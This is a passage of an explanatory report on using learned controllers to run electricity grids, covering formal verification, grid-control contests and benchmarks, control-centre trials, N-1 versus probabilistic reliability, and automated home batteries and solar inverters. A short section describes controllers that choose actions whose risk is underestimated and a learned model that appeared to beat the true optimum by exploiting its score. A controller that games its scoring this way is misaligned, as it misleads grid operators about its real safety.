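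The stated range matters just as much, because a proof for demand between 60 and 100 per cent gives no assurance at 105 per cent on an unusually hot day. Widening the range loosens the bounds and brings in combinations of demand that may never occur, such as one suburb at its minimum while the next is at its peak. A proof usually also assumes a fixed set of connections, so one for an intact grid of 1,000 lines leaves 1,000 single-line outages to check.

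For very large grids, researchers still tend to report averages. *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF* tests a learned model on 9,241 buses, including line outages, and averages the constraint violations over its test cases. It includes only outages for which a simplified calculation has a solution and the power flow equations are numerically well behaved. This selection is reasonable for comparing methods, but it may exclude the outages that would worry an operator most.

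A trained network can behave exactly as proved and still respond wrongly because its measurements are wrong. If a faulty sensor reports 90 MW on a line carrying 110 MW, the network will give the response proved for 90 MW. Engineers can cover small errors by proving that the output remains acceptable for every reading within, say, 2 per cent of the true value. Such a proof covers a dead sensor or a forged signal only if the range includes the readings they produce.

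The proof also applies only to one exact set of weights. Retraining the network, tampering with it or converting it to less precise arithmetic creates a different network that needs a new proof. Engineers can automatically rerun the same list of checks after retraining to see whether any of the properties no longer hold, which reduces the burden.

Someone has to list the properties that a verifier should check. For a learned relay, engineers could include the heavy-load test that NERC introduced after the 2003 blackout and extend it to every lower current and higher voltage. Before the blackout, they might not have thought to include it. A verifier would have confirmed that the San Onofre scheme, which cut off San Diego in 2011, did what its designers specified.

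Fast protection is also harder to verify than dispatch because its possible inputs are harder to specify. The inputs to a dispatch network are demands, and engineers can set a minimum and maximum for each. For a relay network that takes 96 voltage and current samples, they would have to describe every waveform that a fault could produce. Most combinations of 96 numbers are physically impossible, and a proof that had to cover them all would probably fail. Engineers could instead put a circuit model in front of the network and set ranges for only a few quantities, such as the fault's location and resistance. On lines near solar farms, however, the waveform also depends on inverter software, which may be secret.

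## How learned controllers have performed in tests and in service

Proofs and filters limit the harm a learned controller can do, but they do not show how well it does its job. Most published evidence on performance comes from simulation. Some comes from software that ran on live measurements in control centres, and very little comes from learned models that acted directly on a transmission grid.

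Researchers sometimes describe both live control and simulations that start from real measurements as "real-world" evidence. In those simulations, a computer still calculates what each action would do, so only live control tests the action's actual effect.

### The Learning to Run a Power Network contests

In 2019 the French transmission operator RTE launched Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of contests for controllers that run a simulated grid. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) surveys the contests and their winners. Every five simulated minutes, a controller receives the state of the grid and may act to relieve overloaded lines, mainly by changing the topology, meaning which equipment is connected to which.

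Many of these changes happen inside substations, where lines, generators and customers connect to metal conductors called busbars. Each contest substation has two. Suppose two lines feed customers who need 160 MW, and everything is on one busbar. One line carries 110 MW, 10 MW over its limit, and the other carries 50 MW. If the controller moves the second line and customers who need 70 MW to the other busbar, the first line carries 90 MW and the second carries 70 MW. This removes the overload, but each group of customers now depends on a single line.

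Operators can change a grid's topology with breakers they already own, whereas changing a power station's output usually costs money. *Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026) calls this flexibility "highly underutilized". One reason is that the number of possible configurations roughly doubles with each extra piece of equipment at a substation. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, 2023) counted 66,918 topology actions on a 2020 contest grid, more than 97.9 per cent of them at one heavily connected substation.

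A controller can change only one substation and one line at each step, and must then wait before changing the same equipment again. A line that stays overloaded for three steps disconnects. The run ends if any customer or generator is cut off. The simulator handles voltage and the balance of supply and demand, so the contests test only one of an operator's main tasks.

Later contests added planned maintenance, attacks on lines and more renewable generation. In 2021, controllers also earned points for warning a human operator shortly before a failure, and lost points if they failed without a timely warning.

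Scores in the 2020 contest ran from −100 to 100. A controller got −100 for failing at the start, 0 for lasting as long as one that did nothing, and 80 for completing every scenario, with up to 20 more for keeping costs down. A score of 60 therefore does not mean a controller succeeded 60 per cent of the time.

### Learned controllers against rules

Learned controllers performed well on small grids early on. One published in 2021 completed 96.5 per cent of week-long scenarios on a 14-substation grid and needed to act at only three substations.

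On larger grids, most of the successful entries combined learning with rules and simulation. A typical controller does nothing until a line nears its limit. A neural network then proposes several actions, and the controller simulates each one and takes the one with the best result. Only one of the contest solutions that van der Sar and colleagues describe, a 2019 winner, did not use this kind of simulation.

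Controllers with no learning also placed well. In 2020, one came second on the 118-substation grid by simulating a fixed list of 200 actions. In 2022, a learned controller won, but a controller that combined a search through 314 topology actions with conventional optimisation came second. That team also tried reinforcement learning (RL) but could not improve on its search. The third-placed controller chose from 1,000 randomly selected line-switching actions, combined with changes in generation.

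Lehna and colleagues compared the two kinds of controller more directly, using a contest entry that contained both. A program first simulated all the topology actions in many difficult situations and kept the 208 it chose most often. A rule-based controller then used simulation to pick actions from that list. A neural network learned to copy the rule-based controller, and RL then adjusted the network.

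The researchers improved both the rule-based and the learned controller by making them favour actions that would keep the grid stable even after the loss of another line, and return substations to their normal arrangement once the danger had passed. These changes raised the rule-based controller's performance by 27 per cent. Across 30 repetitions with different random events, the two improved controllers performed about equally well, but the learned one needed less computing time.

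This result supports using a network when there is no time to simulate every option, but it does not suggest that the network makes better decisions. The decision tree that Dmitruka and Freivalds distilled from a network also outperformed that network, so a readable controller need not perform worse on these tasks.

### RL2Grid

*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) turned the contest simulator into a standard benchmark. The team included staff from RTE, the British operator National Grid ESO and the German operator 50Hertz. Each run lasts a simulated month, and the main measure is the average share of the month that the grid survives.

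They tested three common RL algorithms alone and with each of two rules based on operators' practice. One rule makes the controller do nothing while every line is below 95 per cent of its limit. The other also restores the normal topology when the grid is calm. The table gives the best result in each case:

| Simulated grid | Best algorithm alone | Best with a rule |
|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 74% | 99% |
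| 36 substations, with maintenance and unexpected line losses | 6% | 29% |
| 118 substations, with maintenance | 15% | 19% |
| 118 substations, with maintenance, unexpected line losses and batteries | 7% | 28% |

At a survival rate of 29 per cent, a controller lasts about nine days. No transmission operator could use such a controller, and these tests were at the easiest level, with only 50 preselected actions. But the algorithms were general-purpose and trained for at most 48 hours, so the results show how hard the task is rather than the best that learning can do.

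Marchesini and colleagues trained a controller with penalties for overloading lines or cutting off customers. It performed poorly even on the 14-substation grid and overloaded lines more severely than controllers trained without those penalties. The researchers suspect that the constrained problem was harder to learn. This is a practical argument for enforcing limits with a separate filter instead of relying on training.

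Real operation is even harder than the benchmark in some ways. The benchmark uses synthetic data, and its largest grid is smaller than many real ones. It disconnects lines at random, whereas operators have to meet the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to withstand the loss of any single component. Real substations also restrict which equipment can connect to which busbar, and engineers disagree about how often they can switch equipment without wearing it out.

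### A controller that searches ahead

In August 2026, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, reported much better results on the 14-substation grid. They adapted AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Their grid controller works as follows:

1. It does nothing until a line reaches 98 per cent of its limit.
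2. It simulates an action and runs the grid forward until a line is in danger again, then tries another action from there. The results form a tree of possible futures.
3. It repeats this up to 250 times, extending the more promising or less explored branches.
4. It takes the action that leads to the longest survival in the tree.

During training, the network learns from the actions the search selects, so that it can guide later searches. The search decides which action to explore next by giving each one a score:

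score = average reward + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

P is the weight the network gives the action, N is the total number of attempts the search has made from this state, n is the number of those attempts that used this action, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1, P is 0.5 for each of two actions, and the search has made 16 attempts. Action A has had 15 of them, with an average reward of 0.8, and scores 0.925. Action B has had one, with a reward of 0.6, and scores 1.6. The search tries B next because one attempt gives little evidence of B's value.

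Each test scenario lasted 8,064 steps, or 28 days. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the algorithms in RL2Grid, served as a comparison:

| Controller | Average steps survived | Share of the period |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 847 | 10.5% |
| PPO, topology actions | 3,250 | 40.3% |
| PPO with tuning and added rules | 7,403 | 91.8% |
| Tree search, original reward | 7,486 | 92.8% |
| Tree search, pass-or-fail reward | 7,937 | 98.4% |

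The pass-or-fail reward gives one point for each step the grid survives and nothing for a collapse or an illegal action. It worked better than rewards that also counted line loading or energy losses, perhaps because those led the search to favour efficiency over survival.

The 98.4 per cent is a share of time, not of scenarios completed. If every failure came halfway through a scenario, about 3 per cent of the scenarios would have ended in collapse. The figure also averages the best result from each of four training runs, so a utility that froze the controller at another point in training might get worse results.

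Learning contributed less than the comparison with AlphaZero suggests. A version that searched without guidance from a trained network survived 7,220 steps, while one with guidance survived 7,250. Zetto and colleagues conclude that the "intelligence" may lie more in the search and in physics-based rules than in what the network learned. Engineers can inspect a search more easily than a network, but the search's choices are only as good as its simulator.

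### Voltage control on a model of New England

The contests leave out voltage, which several other teams have studied. For *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked with ISO New England, which operates the grid in six north-eastern US states. The "real-world" system in the title is a realistic model, and the researchers did not connect the controller to the New England grid.

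The operator's model has about 21,000 buses, but many are separated only by breakers. Merging those left about 1,200 buses and 3,400 branches, which are lines and transformers. In the main test, the controller had to correct voltages after 20 selected outages of one or two elements. The researchers then tested it on 10 outages it had not been trained on, in 5,000 scenarios with varying demand and generation. The controller brought every voltage back within limits in one step.

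That is a good result, but it covers only ten outages. A grid with 3,400 branches has 3,400 possible single outages and about 5.8 million possible pairs. If the 5,000 scenarios counted as independent demands, the zero-failure test would put the failure rate below 0.06 per cent. If the outage is what makes a case difficult, there were only ten demands, and the bound is about 26 per cent. Even that bound assumes randomly chosen outages, but the researchers picked them for variety and difficulty.

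They also tested sceptics' common objection that simulators are inaccurate. On a synthetic 200-bus grid, they trained a controller on a model in which the impedance of every line was wrong by up to 20 per cent, then tested it on the correct model. It still corrected voltages almost as efficiently, although energy losses rose somewhat. This is encouraging for errors in line data, but the test did not cover behaviour missing from the model, such as an inverter that trips unexpectedly.

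Another test on the 200-bus grid exposed a practical problem. The controller changed the settings of all 17 adjustable transformers in 2,605 of 10,000 cases when it had no reward for leaving equipment alone. Adding that reward reduced the number of changes. The study compares learned controllers with one another but not with a conventional voltage controller, so it does not show what a utility would gain by switching.

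### The Jiangsu control centre

The best-documented trial on live data took place in Jiangsu, a province on China's east coast, and grew out of a project called Grid Mind. *Grid Mind*, a 2019 presentation by Shi and Wang, showed a learned controller suggesting an action and a supervisor verifying it before anyone carried it out. Shi and Wang expected the system to assist operators in the medium term and to become the core of an operating "robot" in the long term.

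In November 2019, Diao, Shi and colleagues installed the software described in their 2020 paper, *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, in the control centre of State Grid's Jiangsu company. Every five minutes, it took a snapshot of the grid from the energy management system and calculated new voltage set points for 12 generators at five power plants, which supply the city of Zhangjiagang through 45 substations and about 100 lines.

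Between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020 the team collected 7,249 snapshots. The software produced valid controls for all but about 43 of them, a success rate of 99.41 per cent. In 1,019 snapshots a voltage was outside its limits. The software fully corrected the voltages in 1,014 of these and improved them in the other five. It also cut energy losses on the lines by an average of 3.6 per cent.

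A power flow program calculated all these effects. Diao and colleagues do not report that the set points went to the generators, so the trial is best understood as one in which the controller's output was not used or, at most, served as advice to operators. They wrote that a closed-loop pilot was under way, in which a learned controller would switch capacitors and reactors in a small zone, but they gave no results.

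The test data are also flawed because the team duplicated the snapshots before shuffling them into training and test sets, so many test cases probably had an identical copy in the training data. The 99.41 per cent figure comes from real-time use, which may be a fairer test, but the team updated its models twice a week during that period. For judging a controller with frozen weights, the six weeks therefore count as a trial of about a dozen different controllers.

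A follow-up using Jiangsu data suggests that the task itself was fairly easy. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control*, took 10,433 snapshots from early 2020 and kept 1,000 for testing. They compared learned controllers with a program that chose generator voltages at random until the simulated problem went away:

| Controller | Average steps when successful | Unsolved cases out of 1,000 |
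|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 13 |
| RL, with some randomness | 2.9 | 16 |
| RL, no randomness | 1 | 22 |
| Network trained on successful random choices | 1 | 21 |

Random choices solved slightly more cases than any learned controller, though they were allowed up to 1,000 steps. The learned controllers' single step is valuable on a live grid, where nobody would accept eleven wrong settings before a right one. But software that can simulate its choices first could try those wrong settings without affecting the grid. A fair test would therefore compare learned controllers with a conventional search that uses a simulator, and the only such search Zhou and colleagues tested was random guessing.

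Much of this evidence also comes from overlapping teams. Di Shi co-wrote the Grid Mind presentation, both Jiangsu papers and the New England study. The results would be more convincing if researchers outside these teams replicated them.

### What has acted on a live grid

A later report, *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025), comes closer to live control. It describes learned voltage and line-flow controllers in a provincial control centre in East China, but does not clearly document whether they controlled the live grid. The voltage controller was trained on about 6,000 snapshots and fixed every violation in roughly 3,000 others within two steps. The line-flow controller could adjust 150 generators and kept five important transmission corridors below 90 per cent of their limits within three steps.

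The control centre already ran conventional automatic voltage control around the clock. The researchers tested the learned controller's actions on top of that system and reported better performance than existing methods. This shows that the learned controller could fix problems the conventional system had left, but doesn't show that it could replace that system. They trained and checked the learned controller in the control centre's own software. The paper gives no dates for any live control, no count of commands sent to equipment and no record of operators' interventions.

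It also recommends updating the models daily, which would be incompatible with a review rule like the western one for remedial action schemes. Engineers would need an automatic test for each new version, or a filter that stayed fixed while the model changed.

Other Chinese work is further from live transmission control. *Multi-Stage Transmission Line Flow Control Using Centralized and Decentralized Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) used planning cases from Zhejiang province to automate studies of future conditions. *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested several controllers on operating data from the East China grid. Three of them corrected every frequency problem but left lines overloaded in 68, 86 and 16 cases respectively.

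Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) reported in June that the company had begun piloting RL-based dispatch in Xinchang County. The pilot is on a distribution network, where a mistake would usually affect fewer customers than on the transmission grid.

European operators have helped to develop learned topology tools. Jan Viebahn of TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid and part of Germany's, co-wrote the comparison with rule-based controllers, and the team that won the 2022 contest later described how such a controller could fit into operators' existing work. The results in the comparison and in RL2Grid both come from simulations. Marchesini and colleagues wrote in 2025 that human operators still changed topology by hand, drawing on past practice. These studies do not establish whether TenneT or another European operator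 has put a learned topology tool into service, even just to give operators advice.

PSRC's arc-detecting network, a much simpler learned model, has a clearer role in live operation. For larger controllers, the missing evidence is a public log of live operation that shows which commands reached equipment, which ones operators or filters blocked, and what conventional control would have done instead. Voltage control could produce such a record quickly. A controller that makes a decision every five minutes makes about 105,000 a year. If voltages were out of limits as often as in the Jiangsu trial, about 14 per cent of the time, nearly 15,000 of those decisions would be real demands. Two years without a failure would then supply the 30,000 demands needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. In practice it would take longer, because snapshots taken five minutes apart are often nearly identical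 and so not independent.

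## Whether reliability should be judged by fixed rules or by probability

A public log of live operation would show how often a learned controller erred, but engineers would still have to decide how much error to accept. They can judge reliability by a fixed rule or by a probabilistic criterion, and a controller could meet one but not the other. Under a fixed rule, they check whether the grid survives each failure on a list. Under a probabilistic criterion, they estimate the expected harm from all possible failures and weigh it against the cost of prevention.

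### What the N-1 rule provides

Under the N-1 rule, engineers check a finite list of single failures. A grid with a total of 3,000 lines, transformers and generators has 3,000 to check. Each check has a yes-or-no answer, and anyone with the same model of the grid can repeat it. ENTSO-E's *Biennial Progress Report on Operational Probabilistic Coordinated Security Assessment and Risk Management* (2023) describes the rule as easy to understand and therefore easier to trust.

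A fixed rule also helps investigators after a blackout. Bell (2026), in *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, written for the British energy regulator Ofgem, explains that Britain's security standard was meant to make clear when the system operator must act, may act or need not act. If many customers lose power, investigators can compare the state of the grid just beforehand with the standard and decide whether the operator complied.

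### What the rule leaves out

The rule gives every failure on the list the same weight, even though an overhead line can be 1,000 or even 10,000 times as likely to fail in a storm as in normal weather, according to figures Bell cites. The rule also leaves out the consequences of a failure, so one that would black out a village counts as much as one that would black out a city. Bell calls the risk from failures that are not on the list "residual risk", and operators usually assume it is small without calculating it.

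Real standards are less rigid than this. Britain's operator must also prepare for the loss of both circuits on a double-circuit line, but the standard allows up to 1,500 MW of lost supply in that case. In bad weather the limit falls to 300 MW, if the extra security costs little. These provisions adjust for probability and consequence, but only in a few large steps.

Failures that occur together are the hardest to cover with a fixed list. On 9 August 2019, a short circuit on one British line, an ordinary single failure, caused a brief dip in voltage. Two large power sources failed to ride through the dip, and the fault also tripped small generators on distribution networks. Frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, which triggered automatic load shedding. More than a million customers were affected.

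### Adding up the expected loss

The probabilistic alternative reduces all of this to one quantity:

risk = sum of (probability × consequence) over all events

Suppose an operator faces two possible events in the next hour:

| Event | Probability in the hour | Energy customers would lose | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line fails | 0.001 | 500 MWh | 0.5 MWh |
| Two lines fail together | 0.0001 | 20,000 MWh | 2 MWh |

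The double failure contributes four times as much risk as the single one, but the N-1 rule requires the operator to deal only with the single failure. If customers value a lost megawatt-hour at £10,000, preventing the double failure is worth up to £20,000 an hour and preventing the single failure up to £5,000. If a precaution against either cost £8,000, an operator who compared these values would buy only the one against the double failure, while an operator following the N-1 rule would buy only the one against the single failure.

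These probabilities suit a stormy hour, since a line that failed at that rate all year would fail about nine times. If calm weather made both events 1,000 times less likely, the total expected loss would drop from 2.5 MWh to 0.0025 MWh, worth £25 an hour, but the N-1 rule would still require the same precaution.

If two lines each have a 0.001 probability of failing in a given hour, and their failures are independent, the probability that both fail in that hour is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The table's figure is 100 times higher, as it might be if the lines shared towers. Bell warns that a common cause, or one failure triggering another, can make a combination of failures much more likely than the product of the individual probabilities.

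The Norwegian operator Statnett estimates such probabilities by starting with the average failure rate for lines at a given voltage and adjusting it for each line's own record. It then relates the weather along each segment to the chance of failure and applies the hourly forecast. If a line has 100 segments, each with a 0.00001 chance of failing in the next hour, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100, or about 0.001. According to ENTSO-E's 2023 report, the method ignores wind direction and covers only overhead lines.

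### GARPUR's criterion and its tests

The most thorough European attempt to replace N-1 was GARPUR, a research project that ran from 2013 to 2017 and included seven transmission operators. Its criterion balances customers' expected losses against the cost of precautions, subject to a reliability target. Operators may discard events whose combined risk is small enough, so they study more failures in a storm than in calm weather.

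*Whither probabilistic security management for real-time operation of power systems* (2016) sets out a probabilistic reliability criterion. It accounts for the possibility that corrective action after a failure may also fail, and it caps the probability of severe consequences for customers. Without the cap, an operator could accept a small chance of disaster because the average outcome looked good.

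The French operator RTE tested the approach in simulation on the south-eastern French grid, using data from 2013. GARPUR's *Public Summary of D8.2* (2017) describes the steps:

1. The software chose precautions for the next day from a single forecast.
2. It drew about 100 samples of how the day might differ from the forecast, and adjusted the precautions for each.
3. It simulated failures, along with corrective actions that sometimes did not work.

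RTE compared four criteria: no protection against failures, strict N-1, a probabilistic criterion covering single failures, and one that also covered some double failures. Strict N-1 cost more than the probabilistic criterion for single failures and was only very slightly more reliable. Adding double failures could also raise costs for little gain. When RTE raised the failure rates, the probabilistic criterion for single failures began to behave like strict N-1.

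The results support the idea, but not strongly. The simulation ignored voltage, left out GARPUR's reliability target, and assumed that any failed corrective action would cause a blackout. That assumption made the results depend heavily on the probability that corrective action fails, which is poorly known.

Other pilots concerned planning. GARPUR (2017) reports that in one investment study, choosing the less secure of two designs saved about €130 million, or 25 per cent, because the extra security cost far more than the interruptions it would have prevented. The project advised operators to start by calculating probabilities for the single failures they already study, and to run the new method alongside N-1. It also noted that regulation generally rewards operators for meeting N-1, which gives them little reason to switch.

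### One day in ten years

Planners already use probability to decide how much generating capacity a region needs. In North America they commonly aim for a shortage on no more than one day in ten years, or 0.1 days a year. For each day, they estimate the chance that demand will exceed the capacity still available after breakdowns, then add up the chances. If 20 peak days each have a 0.4 per cent chance of a shortage and other days have almost none, the total is 0.08 days a year, which meets the target. ENTSO-E's *Winter Outlook 2025-2026* uses similar measures, including the expected amount of energy that customers will not receive.

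The one-in-ten standard counts days with a shortage, regardless of severity. A day on which the region is 50 MW short for an hour counts as much as one on which it is 5,000 MW short for ten hours, although the second shortage involves 1,000 times as much energy. The standard is also easier to apply than a probabilistic rule for operating the grid, because generators break down often enough to leave good records and planners need only long-run averages, whereas an operator needs the probability that particular lines will fail in the next hour.

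### Who uses probability in operation

Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) uses probabilities to decide how much inertia and fast-acting reserve to pay for. In 2025 it proposed cutting the minimum inertia, measured as the energy stored in spinning machines, from 120 to 102 gigavolt-ampere seconds and buying another 200 MW of fast response from sources such as batteries. NESO estimated that the lower minimum would save up to £96 million a year.

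Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026) cites NESO's estimate that the extra response would cut the risk of frequency falling below 49.2 Hz from once in 7.3 years to once in 23. It also states that, at the lower inertia, the extra response would provide the same protection as before, which is hard to reconcile with a threefold improvement.

Ofgem refused approval in December 2025 and asked for better evidence. Bell agreed with the general approach but found that NESO had not presented its case clearly enough for others to be fully confident about the level of risk. Ofgem approved the policy on 28 May 2026. NESO will first lower the minimum to 110 and test the grid at reduced inertia for at least ten weeks, instead of the five it had proposed. It has set success criteria for moving on to 102, much as in a staged deployment.

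NESO's policy is still partly a fixed rule. NESO must keep frequency at or above 49.2 Hz after the loss of any single generating unit or similar source, but it does not pay for extra controls to cover every simultaneous loss. Covering them all would double its spending on fast response.

Judging NESO's estimate afterwards will be difficult. If the true risk is once in 23 years, there is about a 20 per cent chance of at least one such fall in five years. If it is once in 7.3 years, the chance is about 50 per cent. Whether or not one happens in that time, the result would not prove the estimate right or wrong.

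Elsewhere, operators use probability mainly to supplement N-1. European rules require a common method for doing so by the end of 2027, and ENTSO-E (2025) reported in December that its members were testing the probability calculations. The Swiss operator, Swissgrid, plans to use a risk-based method from advance planning through to real-time operation. In *Risk-based probabilistic system security assessment*, Raoofsheibani, Berti and colleagues (2026) tested this method on a past case. Swissgrid's usual check, based on a single forecast, had missed congestion that later forced the company to cancel planned maintenance outages. The risk-based method would have flagged the congestion in advance, but one case chosen in hindsight cannot show how many false alarms the method would raise.

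*A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment* (2019) noted that European operators seldom used probabilities in short-term operation. They found probabilistic criteria complex and were satisfied with the results of their existing criteria. That seems to have changed. In *Special Report for SC C2 Power System Operation and Control*, a review of operators' papers for the international grid association CIGRE, Oliveira, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) conclude that control-room staff can no longer rely on "N-1 plus experience" alone.

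### A learned controller under each standard

A fixed rule might require that a controller never overload a line for any demand in a stated range. One proven counterexample, like the six from the 2026 verification competition, would then disqualify the controller, however unlikely that demand is. Under a risk criterion, engineers would also estimate how often such demand occurs and how much harm the overload would do, then compare the controller's total risk with that of the existing control.

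With invented numbers, the comparison for a set of relays might be:

| Control | Needless trips a year, at 5 MWh each | Missed trips a year, at 10,000 MWh each | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 20 | 0.1 | 1,100 MWh |
| Learned | 40 | 0.05 | 700 MWh |

The learned control makes about twice as many errors but does about a third less expected harm, because it misses fewer faults.

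A fixed rule is not always harder for learned models to meet than a probabilistic one. If the worst a learned device can do is disconnect one healthy line, the N-1 rule already requires the grid to withstand that error, however likely it is. The exception is a needless trip during a fault elsewhere. Most of the needless trips that setting, logic and design errors caused in the western interconnection in 2024 were of this kind.

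A risk criterion also gives operators a reason to use fast controllers. An operator could let more power flow on a line in normal conditions and rely on a controller to reduce it after a grid failure. Suppose the grid failure has a probability of 0.001 in an hour, the controller fails once in 1,000 attempts, and the resulting blackout leaves 20,000 MWh of demand unserved. The expected loss is then 0.02 MWh an hour, or £200 at £10,000 per megawatt-hour, and the value of the extra flow might easily exceed that. But if the controller really fails once in 20 attempts, the expected loss rises to £10,000 an hour. The controller's failure rate also had a large influence on RTE's results.

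### When the probabilities are wrong

Rare events leave few records. Bell reports that NESO based its probabilities for near-simultaneous losses on six years of data, and Swissgrid's failure rates also come from six years of data. By the zero-failure calculation, showing directly that an event happens less than once in 23 years would require about 69 years without one.

Some proposed reliability targets are far too strict to test. *Failure Probability Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2020) describes a dispatch method that lets an operator choose a limit on the failure rate, such as 10⁻⁶ per second (one failure in about 12 days) or 10⁻¹⁵ per second (one in about 32 million years).

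Supporters of the probabilistic approach can reply that a decision may be sound even if the estimate is poor. In the earlier example, the double failure carries more risk than the single one unless the double failure's probability is below 0.000025, a quarter of the estimate. Engineers can also choose pessimistic values, as NESO does when it treats losses a few minutes apart as simultaneous. The N-1 rule has the same problem, because leaving double failures off the list has the same effect as giving them a probability of zero.

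That reply is weaker when two controls have similar expected losses. If the learned relays missed 0.1 trips a year instead of 0.05, their expected loss would be 1,200 MWh, which is more than that of the conventional relays. The decision therefore depends on whether the learned relays miss one trip in 10 years or one in 20 years, and no trial of reasonable length could distinguish those rates.

PSRC saw a danger that identical copies of a network could make errors in many places at once. Bell warns that testing cannot completely rule out such errors. Suppose 100 devices each trip needlessly once in ten years. If the trips are separate and cause a loss of 5 MWh each, the expected loss is 50 MWh a year. If a shared flaw makes all 100 trip together once in ten years and causes a 200,000 MWh blackout, the expected loss is 20,000 MWh a year. Each device has the same error rate in both cases, so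 tests of single devices would not reveal the difference.

The risk formula accounts for a failure shared by many devices only if someone thinks to include it. The N-1 rule does not account for such failures, as the Blue Cut fire showed. To reduce this risk, engineers could use different software in different places or cap the number of devices that run the same model. Updates can fix a flaw on every device, but they can also introduce a new one on all of them.

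### When a controller exploits the estimate

A controller that searches for the action with the lowest estimated risk will tend to choose one whose risk is underestimated. Suppose 10,000 actions are equally risky and the estimates have random errors of about 10 per cent. The action with the lowest estimate will appear nearly 40 per cent safer than it is. With only ten actions, the gap would be about 15 per cent. Systematic errors are worse. If the risk model leaves out voltage, as RTE's did, causing overvoltage does not raise an action's estimated risk, so the controller will not avoid it.

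Learned models already make this mistake with simpler scores, as Zhang and colleagues' penalty-only network did when it appeared to beat the true optimum.

The risk estimate may itself come from a learned model. Probabilistic methods require so many simulations that GARPUR used machine learning to imitate operators' short-term decisions, which cut computing time by several orders of magnitude. *Chance-Constrained Outage Scheduling using a Machine Learning Proxy* (2018) uses a similar model to schedule maintenance while limiting the probability of unreliable operation. A learned controller that optimised a risk estimate from such a model could exploit errors that a full simulation would have exposed.

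Engineers can reduce this danger by limiting the number of actions, testing the controller on a separate, more detailed model that wasn't used in training, and keeping fixed limits that apply however low the estimated risk is. Fixed rules alone don't remove the danger, because dispatch software that minimises cost under N-1 tends to run the grid up to the limits for the listed failures, which may leave the grid more exposed to unlisted ones.

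ENTSO-E's draft method combines the two standards. If a simulated failure leads to a cascade, the software marks the risk as unacceptable by assigning it a very high or infinite cost instead of calculating the energy lost. For smaller losses, it multiplies probability by consequence. Engineers could judge a learned controller the same way by prohibiting any action that could start a cascade and comparing its other errors with those of the existing control. They would still need to decide which combinations of failures are too unlikely to simulate, because a failure with infinite cost is unacceptable however unlikely it is.

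## Algorithms that already act on homes, batteries and data centres

At the grid edge, the customer end of the network, software already adjusts solar panels, batteries and data centres without an operator approving each action. If risk is probability multiplied by consequence, a device that can do little damage needs little proof that it is reliable, which helps explain this autonomy. Much of the software contains no learned model, so it is a weaker precedent for learned control than it appears.

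### Voltage curves in rooftop solar

Rooftop solar panels raise the local voltage when they export power, and their inverters can lower it by absorbing reactive power. Under the IEEE 1547 standard, an inverter can measure the voltage where it connects and use a fixed curve to determine how much reactive power to absorb or supply.

A typical curve might have the inverter exchange no reactive power between 98 and 102 per cent of normal voltage, then absorb steadily more until it reaches 44 per cent of its rating at 108 per cent. An inverter rated at 5 kilovolt-amperes would absorb 1.1 kilovars at 105 per cent, halfway up the slope, and 2.2 kilovars at 108 per cent. That leaves room for at most √(5² − 2.2²), or about 4.5 kW, of solar power. The standard gives reactive power priority, so the owner loses any solar output above that limit. Narang, Mahmud and colleagues (2021), in *An Overview of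 Issues Related to IEEE Std 1547-2018 Requirements*, cite studies that found the loss minimal for most systems. A second curve cuts solar output if voltage keeps rising. A presentation from ESIG, a technical association for grid engineers, recommends starting that cut at 106 per cent, as a backstop.

This is a formula written by engineers, much like a governor's droop, and nothing in it is learned. Even so, permission took years. The 2003 version of IEEE 1547 prohibited small generators from regulating voltage, and an amendment in 2014 allowed it. The 2018 version required every new device to be capable of it, though utilities still decide whether to switch it on.

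Most utilities that use the curves pick one for their whole territory. The Pennsylvania utility PPL Electric instead calculates a curve for each inverter or group of inverters from its size, location and voltage history, according to the utility's *Volt/VAR Curve & Ride-Through Settings Guidelines*. A learned model could do that calculation, and the standard already limits the settings it could choose. That would be a small-scale example of the third position, with learning confined to the settings.

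### Home batteries and large batteries

A virtual power plant is a group of small devices, such as home batteries or car chargers, that a company called an aggregator controls over the internet as if they were one power station. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) ran a two-year trial of eight virtual power plants, all using batteries, with about 7,150 households and 31 MW in total. AEMO (2021) found the plants highly effective at correcting sudden changes in frequency, including after large generators tripped.

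A battery responds to frequency by a simple rule, either changing its output in proportion to the deviation or switching at a threshold. The aggregator's software makes the slower decision about when to charge and discharge. It mostly stores the household's own solar power for the evening, and sometimes responds to market prices. Learned models can help by forecasting sunshine, demand and prices, and a poor forecast usually only costs someone money.

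Owners of large batteries sell into the market directly, often using software to write their bids. Suppose the software forecasts a price of $40 per megawatt-hour at noon and $120 in the evening, for a battery that loses 15 per cent of the energy it stores. Buying 100 MWh costs $4,000, and selling the remaining 85 MWh earns $10,200. If the evening price turns out to be $45, the owner loses $175. GridBeyond sells such software and describes its platform as "AI-powered", with fully automated dispatch, but the optimisation it describes relies on a conventional solver. Even when a learned forecast shapes the bid, the market operator's dispatch software accepts or rejects that bid and enforces the line limits.

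### Data centres that cut load on request

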